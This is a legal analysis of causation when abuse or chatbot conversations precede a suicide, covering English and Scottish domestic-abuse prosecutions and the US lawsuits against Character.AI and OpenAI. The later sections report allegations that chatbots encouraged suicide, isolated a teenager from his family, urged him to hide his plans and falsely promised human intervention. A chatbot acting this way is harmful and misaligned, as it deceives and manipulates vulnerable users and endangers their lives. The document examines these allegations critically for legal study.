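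The appeal judges said that unlawful violence towards someone with a "fragile and vulnerable personality" could arguably be manslaughter if it was a material cause of that person's suicide. They also thought the case would have gone to trial if the prosecution had relied solely on the psychiatrist who diagnosed depression. They did not rule on Roberts's "last straw" argument, which nobody had asked them to decide.

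In 2015 Parliament removed part of the difficulty by making controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative an offence in England and Wales. The offence covers repeated conduct that has a serious effect on the victim, even without bodily harm. Prosecutors can therefore charge the pattern of abuse as a crime, but for manslaughter they must still prove that it was physically dangerous and caused the death.

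### Allen's guilty plea

In 2017 Nicholas Allen pleaded guilty to the manslaughter of Justene Reece, who had killed herself after he abused her. The law professor Susan Edwards includes his case in a review of these prosecutions for *Counsel* magazine. The plea showed that a conviction was possible, but it set no precedent on causation because no judge or jury had to decide whether the abuse caused her death.

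Edwards also mentions *R v Cenci* (1989), another manslaughter case that ended in a guilty plea. A woman had died while escaping her boyfriend's violence. That case was legally simpler because courts have long held that a reasonable attempt to escape an attack does not break the chain of causation, and a person trying to escape does not intend to die.

### Wallace: a choice forced by an injury

In September 2015 Berlinah Wallace threw acid at her former partner, Mark van Dongen, who had recently left her. He lost part of a leg and most of his sight, and was left paralysed from the neck down and in constant pain. In January 2017 doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. At Wallace's trial, Mrs Justice May withdrew the murder charge from the jury because she thought van Dongen's free choice and the doctors' actions had broken the chain of causation.

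The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v Wallace* (2018), holding that a jury could find that van Dongen's decision was a direct response to injuries that still caused him unbearable suffering, and so was not the product of "free and unfettered volition". More than 15 months had passed since the attack, but its effects had never stopped, and he had no history of suicidal feelings that might have offered another explanation. *Kennedy* was different because the man who injected himself in that case was not responding to a situation that the defendant had unlawfully created.

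The judges proposed two questions for a jury that accepted van Dongen would not have chosen to die without the attack:

- Was the attack a significant and operating cause of his death?
- Was it reasonably foreseeable, at the time of the attack, that he would end his life because of his injuries?

The judgment quotes an example from the legal scholar John Smith that shows why the second question is needed. Builders cheated an elderly man into paying £4,000 for minor work, and he killed himself in distress. He would have lived if they had not cheated him, but it is much less clear that anyone could have expected him to kill himself.

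Albion Chambers' *Adam Vaitilingam QC secures conviction in groundbreaking case* reports that Wallace's main defence at her retrial was that she had not thrown the acid deliberately, and her second was that even if she had, it was not murder. On 17 May 2018, The Wire Science's *Murder or Suicide?* records, the jury convicted her of the acid attack but acquitted her of murder. It did so even though van Dongen's injuries were severe and it was allowed to find causation. The conviction means that the jury rejected her main defence, so it probably had doubts about causation or foreseeability.

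Some academic lawyers think *Wallace* was wrong not to treat van Dongen's choice as his own. In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal discussed their criticism and asked the Supreme Court to consider how far *Kennedy* reaches, partly because prosecutors had begun to bring homicide charges over suicides that followed domestic abuse. Scottish Legal News reports that three organisations concerned with such deaths made written submissions to the Supreme Court, and that the court concluded *Kennedy* remains good law. In England and Wales, prosecutors must therefore still show that an abused person's decision to die was not free, deliberate and informed.

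### Lee Milne in Glasgow

Kimberly Milne, aged 28, killed herself in Dundee on 27 July 2023. On 2 March 2026 a jury at the High Court in Glasgow convicted her husband, Lee Milne, of culpable homicide and of abusing her over 18 months. In the Judiciary of Scotland's *HMA v Lee Milne* (2026), the judge, Lady Drummond, says that Milne repeatedly beat and choked his wife. He also insulted her, checked her phone, controlled her money and transport, and tried to cut her off from her family.

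By that July the couple had separated. On the day his wife died, Milne knew she was in distress but drove erratically with her in the car, shouted at her and threw something at her. CCTV footage showed her cowering while he shouted, and walking away as he drove at her, according to *Domestic abuser who caused death of wife sentenced following landmark prosecution*, an account by Scotland's public prosecution service (COPFS). She killed herself shortly afterwards.

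The jury had to decide whether Milne had abused his wife, Kimberly, and whether the abuse had caused her death. Prosecutors argued that the abuse was a significant contributing factor. Lady Drummond acknowledged that Kimberly Milne had faced several difficulties, some before she met her husband. The prosecution used her vulnerability to support its case, arguing that he had deliberately exploited it.

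The conviction over Kimberly Milne's death was for causing a suicide, because COPFS says the couple were both on foot by the time she died, and Lady Drummond said that her partner's actions had brought Milne to "a point of despair". Edwards instead writes that Milne was trying to escape the car when she died, which would make the case resemble *Cenci*.

Lady Drummond sentenced Milne to eight years in prison, followed by three years of supervision. She said the abuse alone would have merited four years and the culpable homicide alone seven. She considered the harm of domestic abuse cumulative, because each act adds to the victim's fear and wears down her confidence and independence. But the jury had also seen footage of Milne's behaviour just before the death, so the verdict does not show that the jury would have convicted him of culpable homicide on the earlier abuse alone.

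Scots law may also have made the prosecution easier. In *MacAngus v HM Advocate* (2009), a case about drug deaths, Scottish judges declined to follow *Kennedy* and held that a victim's deliberate act does not always break the chain of causation.

### Christopher Trybus in Winchester

Tarryn Baird killed herself in November 2017. Prosecutors charged her husband, Christopher Trybus, with manslaughter, rape, and controlling or coercive behaviour. They alleged that he had physically and sexually abused her, monitored where she went, restricted her money and isolated her from her family, and that this abuse contributed significantly to her death.

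The allegations resembled those against Milne, but here prosecutors relied mainly on what Baird had told the police, her GP, a Women's Aid worker and others, and on a series of injuries. Trybus denied ever abusing her. *Katy Thorne KC and Omran Belhadi represent alleged domestic abuser acquitted*, published by his barristers' chambers, Doughty Street, says he claimed to have been abroad when Baird suffered some of the injuries, including serious bruising. Four alibi witnesses supported him, and no travel records showed that he had returned. The defence argued that most of her injuries must have been self-inflicted. Trybus also suggested that she was traumatised after witnessing an armed carjacking in South Africa in 2015.

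The jury needed to ask whether the abuse had caused Baird's death only if it was first sure that the abuse had happened. On 22 April 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, it acquitted Trybus on every count. The jury did not have to believe the defence to acquit him. Edwards nevertheless presumes that jurors accepted the defence's claims about false allegations, and calls its explanation for the suicide fanciful.

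Since the jury was not sure that Trybus had abused Baird, it probably never reached the question of causation. His acquittal therefore gives no reason to think that an English jury would reject the argument that succeeded against Milne. But it shows how hard that argument is to prove when the main witness is dead and nobody else saw the abuse.

### Proven abuse without a homicide conviction

The trial of Ryan Wellings is a better test of causation. His partner, Kiena Dawes, killed herself in July 2022 and left a note blaming him. In January 2025 a jury acquitted him of manslaughter, but he received a six-year sentence for assault and for controlling or coercive behaviour. The jury was not sure that he was criminally responsible for her death, even though serious abuse had been proved.

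The judge, as quoted by Edwards, said that Wellings had repeatedly told Dawes she might as well kill herself, and had convinced her that she was worthless and had nobody to turn to. He also said that, according to the jury's verdict, "that assault did not cause Ms Dawes' death". His wording suggests the manslaughter charge depended on a particular attack. If so, the verdict does not settle whether a jury would accept the whole pattern of abuse as the cause of a suicide.

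There are too few trials to show a trend. Doughty Street Chambers understands that Trybus's was the third prosecution of its kind in England and Wales, while Newswav's *Man convicted of causing his wife's suicide* reports five, with one confirmed manslaughter conviction. By comparison, a national project that reviews such deaths recorded 150 suspected suicides following partner abuse in 2025.

Prosecutors can avoid having to prove causation by charging only the abuse. After Chloe Holland's death, her partner Marc Masterton, who had told her to take her own life, received a 41-month sentence for coercive behaviour. Another man received a 21-month sentence after texting his partner that she should kill herself and that nobody would miss her.

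An inquest cannot convict anyone, but it can reach a different conclusion from a criminal court about the same death. Steven Gane was convicted of assaulting and controlling Kellie Sutton but was never charged with manslaughter over her suicide. In 2023 a second inquest concluded that she had been unlawfully killed. Inquests apply the civil standard of proof, so they can reach this conclusion even if a criminal jury has acquitted the defendant.

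In April 2026 the Court of Appeal corrected a coroner who had said it "simply cannot be known" whether an earlier arrest would have prevented a woman's death after domestic abuse. Gatehouse Chambers' *Court of Appeal reopens scope of inquest in domestic abuse death* (2026) explains that the coroner should have asked whether, on the balance of probabilities, police action might have made a material contribution to preventing her death. That test allows more uncertainty about what would otherwise have happened than a criminal trial does.

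### What can keep the chain intact

The victim's known vulnerability makes suicide more foreseeable and may bring the case within *Kennedy*'s exception for vulnerable people. Violent defendants face a stricter rule. In *R v Blaue*, where a woman refused medical treatment on religious grounds after a stabbing, the court held that people who use violence must take their victims as they find them. *Blaue* does not extend that rule to someone who is merely unkind to a vulnerable person.

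An isolated victim has fewer people who might contradict the abuser or help her. If the abuser has also persuaded her that nobody cares about her, her decision to die may not be properly informed. That deception bears directly on her decision, unlike Field's secret intention when he supplied the whisky. The argument is plausible, but no jury in these cases has clearly convicted on that basis.

Persistent abuse can give a small final act a much greater effect, as Roberts suggested in *Dhaliwal*. It can also weaken the victim's ability to choose. In March 2026 the coroner Samantha Marsh warned that the law on mental capacity does not recognise how living in fear of an abuser can impair someone's decisions. Her concern supports treating some of these suicides as not fully free choices, though prosecutors would still need evidence about the particular victim.

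A short gap between the abuse and the suicide helps to show what prompted the suicide, and a person who acts immediately after an attack may have had no chance to deliberate. A long gap does not by itself defeat the prosecution if the harm continues, as it did in *Wallace*.

In England and Wales, none of these factors is enough for unlawful act manslaughter without a separate crime. It is not a crime to know that someone is vulnerable or to speak to them shortly before they die. Isolating or persistently mistreating someone can amount to the offence of coercive behaviour, but only between partners, former partners and relatives. If there was no violence, prosecutors would also have to show that the behaviour carried an obvious risk of physical harm. The cases against Wellings, Milne and Trybus all included allegations of violence, so none tested that requirement.

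Massachusetts did not require a separate crime in Carter's case, because recklessly overbearing Roy's will was enough. The nearest English alternative is gross negligence manslaughter, which also needs no separate crime. But it does require a duty of care, and a person who only talks to someone about suicide will often not owe one.

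## The first chatbot lawsuits, 2023 to January 2026

In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties, the father of two young children, died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow gave her account in La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). He had become very anxious about climate change. The chatbot nearly always followed his reasoning, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. He suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. When he told it about his suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him.

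His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and the psychiatrist who had treated him agreed. Theirs is an opinion about factual cause, and the widow had also been worried about his mental state before the conversations became intense. Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, called the death a "grave precedent" and said it was important to establish who was responsible. The chatbot's American developer began directing users who mentioned suicide to prevention services. No court is known to have ruled on what caused the death.

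### The claims over Sewell Setzer's death

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, filed the first wrongful-death lawsuit against a chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. He had been using Character.AI, an app for chatting with characters, many based on celebrities or fictional people.

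In her *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway summarised Garcia's allegations. Setzer allegedly downloaded the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, with whom he felt he had fallen in love. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

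His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Garcia alleged that he found it five days later and promised the character that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came at once, it replied, "please do my sweet king". He took his own life moments later.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which she later dropped from the suit. The founders had developed chatbots at Google before starting Character Technologies, and they returned to Google in 2024. Garcia alleged wrongful death, a design defect, failure to warn, negligence, negligence per se, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

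Garcia argued in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) that the company could have made the app much safer for children at little or no extra cost. In the amended complaint on which Conway ruled, she alleged that the characters hesitated and stuttered like people, appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real. The app did not check users' ages, let them exclude indecent content, or give them a way to report problems.

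Blaming the design makes a claim look less like an attack on speech and lets the family use product liability law, but it changes what they must prove about causation. Garcia would have had to show that a safer design would probably have saved her son, not only that a character's messages influenced him.

### The comparison with songs, films and games

Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss the case in January 2025. Its main argument, according to Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025), was that courts had consistently used the First Amendment to reject claims that films, games and other media had led a young person to suicide or homicide. According to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025), the company compared its app with an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its characters with the computer-controlled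 characters in video games.

The company argued in its reply brief that its users have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports. Calvert points out that this argument lets a court avoid deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or its creators. Garcia answered that the First Amendment protects speech, not a program's predictions of text, and that it would not protect output this harmful even if the output were speech, Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports.

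A chatbot answers one person, unlike the Osbourne recording in *McCollum*. This distinguishes chatbots less clearly from video games, because when the US Supreme Court gave games First Amendment protection in 2011, it counted the player's interaction with the virtual world among the features that made them expressive. A better distinction is that writers usually script what a game character says, whereas nobody at Character Technologies wrote the messages that Setzer received.

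### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In her order of 21 May 2025, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an age limit on behalf of young male customers. But users' rights would help the company only if the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was.

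Conway thought the defendants had listed similar media without explaining what made a chatbot similar. Books and games are protected because they communicate ideas, and the defendants had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) did so. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm that removes posts supporting a particular view carries out a human choice about what to express. She questioned whether the same is true if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the AI tool's decisions.

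Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds but left the company free to raise that defense again with more evidence. Courthouse News overstated this ruling in its headline, which said that chatbots are not protected by the First Amendment.

The free speech organisation FIRE calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It also filed a brief urging an appeal court to review the question immediately and arguing that AI speech is still speech. Before the ruling, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued that a model's output is not speech because it is generated by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. TLPC added that a court would in any case need evidence before deciding.

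Barrett's opinion gives little support to either side, because she was asking a question about removing other people's posts, not about writing new text. Each side's argument could also help the other. Garcia wanted to show that the company had deliberately given its characters a seductive, human manner, but the more deliberate that manner was, the more the output resembles the company's own expression. If the company claims the messages as expression, it becomes harder for it to deny any role in their content.

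### The app as a product, and the duty of care

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Conway followed a Florida trial court that had allowed a product liability claim against the taxi company Lyft over an app that allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

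Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She thought the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms could count as defects, and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

That division is easier to apply to an age check, which is clearly part of the design, than to a character's stutter, which consists of words. But the age check raises a causation problem. Until 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over, so a check that only enforced the rating would have admitted a 14-year-old. Garcia would have needed to show that a check would have led to something more, such as a restricted version for teenagers, and that the restrictions would have made a difference.

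Under Florida negligence law, a defendant normally has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken that person into custody or control, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical control over Setzer but argued that the company's control over its app was enough. Conway found that she had cited no legal authority for this.

Conway instead found a duty in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), under which anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and who is in a position to control that risk, must take reasonable precautions. Garcia's detailed allegations that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app were sufficient. On this reasoning, a developer differs from the pastors in *Nally*, who had not created the danger. However, the *McCain* test concerns a general threat, so satisfying it does not show that one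 boy's suicide was a foreseeable result of his conversations.

### Google, the founders and the claim that failed

Google said that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway allowed the claims against it to continue on two theories:

- Google may have been liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed technology and helped to integrate it into the app. Conway noted that it would not have been enough for the company to use similar technology that Google had made public.
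- Google may have aided and abetted Character Technologies. This requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of such models, and on computing services that she said the app could not have run without.

Shazeer later disputed part of this account in a sworn declaration in August 2025. He said that the company's model contained no proprietary Google code or data, and that the company got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023.

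Both founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway refused for the time being to dismiss the claims against them and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence that the company was in effect their personal instrument.

The only claim Conway dismissed outright was intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida usually requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and all the conduct here took place through a screen. It was also directed at Setzer, not at his mother, who was not present. California's courts required less in *Tate*, where threats and public accusations could be enough.

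### What the order decided about causation

A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they could plausibly support a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death. She noted that Garcia had repeatedly alleged that it did, and that the alleged defect was a human-like design that led Setzer to read too much into the characters' words.

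The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida discussed proximate cause only in connection with the failure to warn. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Judge Conway held that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known the dangers.

Conway did not consider whether the suicide was a superseding cause. She also let the negligence per se claim proceed without asking whether the underlying statute, which prohibits simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16, was meant to prevent suicide. Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

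In September 2025, while opposing Shazeer's second attempt to leave the case, Garcia's lawyers said their most significant evidence was a message that Setzer had sent to the character minutes before he died. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, is accompanied by the public copy of the court papers, in which the message's wording is redacted. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to read the message because Character Technologies claimed it as a trade secret. Her lawyers argued that causation was a question for the fact-finder and that it was too early to make her prove it.

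That message might have clarified what Setzer meant by coming home. In the exchange that Conway quoted, the character never mentions death, and Setzer had earlier told it that he would keep living and trying to get back to it. The company could have argued that the character was only continuing a love story. Garcia would presumably have answered that Setzer had already confided suicidal thoughts, which made the invitation dangerous even as part of a love story.

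A jury would also have had to consider his diagnosis and the loss of his phone. If the app had caused his illness, as Garcia alleged, the illness would be a step in the chain of causation rather than a rival explanation, much as Thomas Corr's depression was in the English case. The therapist's different view would have counted against Garcia, though the therapist formed it without knowing about the app.

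### The settlements of January 2026

Other families had sued by then. Garcia's lawyers filed a case in Texas in December 2024 over alleged harm to two other minors, and lawsuits followed in Colorado and New York.

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) describes the agreements as settlements in principle that still needed final terms and court approval. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) reports that the filings did not disclose the terms. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit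 linked to teen suicide* (2026), Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case.

The parties settled before the May 2026 deadline for gathering evidence, so no judge or jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death. Conway's order does not bind other courts, including those hearing the claims against OpenAI that began with the Raine family's lawsuit in August 2025.

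## The ChatGPT lawsuits, August 2025 to December 2026

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their *Complaint* (2025) included claims for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. By December 2026 a single judge was managing their case together with 32 others.

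### The Raine family's allegations

The parents give a fuller account in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed later. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and that by late autumn he had told it about his anxiety and said that the thought of suicide calmed him. ChatGPT allegedly answered that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". Five days before he died, when he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly told him that he did not owe them his survival.

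The parents also allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from people who might have helped. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew just the side of him he chose to show, whereas it had seen everything. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to.

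Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025. They say it continued the conversation after he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, offered to draft a suicide note, and helped with his preparations a few hours before his mother found him.

The exchange about being found may be the family's best evidence of factual cause. Adam seems to have been undecided, like Conrad Roy when he got out of his truck, and ChatGPT's reply allegedly pushed him away from rescue. The family also has the exchange in writing, whereas the only account of what Michelle Carter told Roy came from a message she sent two months later. But Roy went back to the truck right after Carter's instruction, so the strength of the comparison depends on how soon Adam died after this exchange and what happened in between.

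The parents blame ChatGPT's design as well as its individual replies, citing its memory of personal details, human-like manner, sycophancy and tendency to prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safety rules. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly instructed it to help users who raised the subject "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead instructed the model to take extra care. Adam's use allegedly rose afterwards, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language.

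That increase is weak evidence about the February change, because a worsening illness could also explain it, and ChatGPT had allegedly begun discussing methods in January. Adam started using ChatGPT four months after the May 2024 change, so there is no record of how he responded to the old refusals. A refusal might have led him to confide in his parents or to turn to another website. The family will have to persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have made a difference.

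### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers gave several reasons, which rely on different parts of causation law.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. This is mainly an argument about factual cause. If Adam repeatedly ignored advice to get help, better replies might not have saved him. But the count means little without knowing what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. Giving him a crisis line's number does not cancel encouragement later in the same conversation, and 100 referrals is a small total for someone who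 allegedly reached 300 chats a day.

The referrals could even help the family prove foreseeability, because they suggest that the software had detected a risk of suicide. The parents allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also allege the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

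OpenAI's lawyers also said Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. This is a stronger argument on factual cause, because it suggests he might have died anyway. But it is not a complete defence under California's substantial factor test, which allows a suicide to have several causes. Adam had apparently had these thoughts for years, but he died about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. That timing favours his parents, although a jury would need to know what else changed in those months.

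According to the company, Adam also said that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him. The company's account points to other causes of the death, and perhaps to other people's failures as intervening events. But failing to notice someone's distress rarely breaks the chain of causation, since the person who failed to notice it did not create the danger. The argument also relies on what a distressed boy told a chatbot about his family. If ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans, as his parents allege, its replies may be part of the reason his family did not act.

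Misuse is the defence that deals most directly with legal cause. OpenAI said that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT "directly and proximately" caused his harm, TechSpot reports. In its terms of use, OpenAI prohibits users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also tells them not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, which is more relevant to false information than to encouragement.

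In California, misuse relieves a manufacturer of all responsibility only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to show this, because a company that instructs its model how to discuss suicide must expect some users to raise the subject. Misuse could still reduce the damages, as Martin Lynch's responsibility for his own death did in the English police case. A jury would compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person his age, which would probably limit any reduction. According to PC Gamer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

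Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also questioned whether anyone can identify a cause of the death at all. This is the familiar objection that a suicide has too many causes for a court to separate. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that misuse was the direct and proximate cause, but defendants may plead contradictory defenses.

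*OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, lists Section 230 as another defence. This federal law protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, and it could defeat a claim even if the chatbot's words had caused the death. It is doubtful that the law covers replies written by the company's own model, because no other person provided them.

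### Four more deaths

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had both worked on the Garcia case, filed seven more lawsuits in California. Four concern suicides, and the other three were brought by people who say ChatGPT gave them delusions (Tech Justice Law Project, *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases*, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

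The plaintiffs' lawyers summarised the cases when they asked for a single judge to manage them. Their request accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). All four families claim strict product liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. They differ in the following ways:

| Person who died | Age | What ChatGPT allegedly did | Criminal statutes cited to prove negligence |
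|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Caused his mental illness and encouraged his suicide | Encouraging suicide; manslaughter |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Caused delusions and suicidal thoughts after he turned to it for help | Encouraging suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the lawyers give both) | Coached him through a suicide plan and falsely promised human help | Encouraging suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Caused delusions and suicidal thoughts | Encouraging suicide |

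Shamblin's parents attribute both his mental illness and his suicide to ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If they prove this, his illness would support their case on causation, as Setzer's might have supported his mother's. It could also help them show he was not acting freely, which matters more in the Shamblin and Ceccanti cases than in Lacey's, because Lacey was a minor.

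The lawyers use the phrase "AI-related delusional disorder" for all four deaths and for Adam Raine's, although his parents emphasise anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The phrase does not name an established diagnosis. Each family will need medical evidence about the person who died, because proving that ChatGPT can cause delusions would not prove that it caused them in that person.

Enneking's case includes an unusual allegation of deception. Over several months before he died in August 2025, ChatGPT allegedly agreed that suicide was his only way out. It also allegedly told him that if he described imminent plans, the conversation would go to the police. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his mother alleges that he spent hours on his last day giving those details and waiting for help, but that no system of human review existed.

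This resembles the swimmer comparison in *Field*, which failed for lack of evidence that Farquhar had relied on being rescued. Enneking's alleged messages could be evidence of such reliance. A California civil court would not apply *Field*, but the false promise could still matter to factual cause, because Enneking might have contacted someone else if he had known that nobody was coming.

### Using criminal statutes to prove negligence

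All four families also rely on negligence per se, which the Raines do not. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the breach proximately caused the harm, and the statute was designed to prevent that kind of harm and to protect people like the victim. The families don't need a criminal conviction, because a civil jury can decide whether the defendant probably broke the statute.

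The families base this argument on section 401 of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The section easily meets the last two conditions because its purpose is to prevent suicide.

Showing that OpenAI broke section 401 is much harder, because *McCollum* requires specific intent and direct participation. ChatGPT's alleged help to particular users is closer to participation than the music in that case was. But a chatbot cannot commit a crime, and nobody has alleged that an OpenAI employee read these conversations and wanted the user to die. The families can argue that the company deliberately chose the design that produced the replies, but Justice Croskey rejected a similar argument about CBS's intent.

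Shamblin's parents avoid the problem of intent by also citing section 192(b), which defines involuntary manslaughter. The crime can include a lawful act done "without due caution and circumspection", which California courts interpret as carelessness much worse than ordinary negligence. Manslaughter also requires proof that the defendant caused the death. A plaintiff who can prove both gross carelessness and causation has already proved an ordinary negligence claim, so the presumption adds little.

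Neither statute settles whether a user's suicide is a superseding cause. If a court decides that it is, the negligence per se claim will fail along with the other negligence claims.

### The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

California allows one judge to manage related cases from different counties in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy approved one for 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* and the four described above. It is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it.

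Murphy paused all 12 cases, including challenges to the pleadings, until a coordination judge took over. Such a challenge, which resembles the motion to dismiss in *Garcia*, could give a court its first opportunity to consider whether suicide is a superseding cause in these cases.

Coordination allows one judge to make common rulings on what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o or whether ChatGPT is a product, but a single jury will not hear every case, and the effect of the conversations on each user will still need separate proof. The plaintiffs' lawyers compared their cases to lawsuits over faulty Ford vehicles, which an appeal court considered suitable for coordination even though each vehicle had its own repair history. The comparison justifies sharing evidence about the design, but it helps less with causation because a user's mental history is much harder to reconstruct than a car's repairs.

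The litigation has grown quickly. In June 2026, another mother sued over the suicide of her daughter, who had allegedly confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. At a hearing on 24 July, the judge began planning how the cases would proceed. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of cases could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation may last years.

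By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove negligence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Judge Conway had allowed some of those theories to proceed in *Garcia*.

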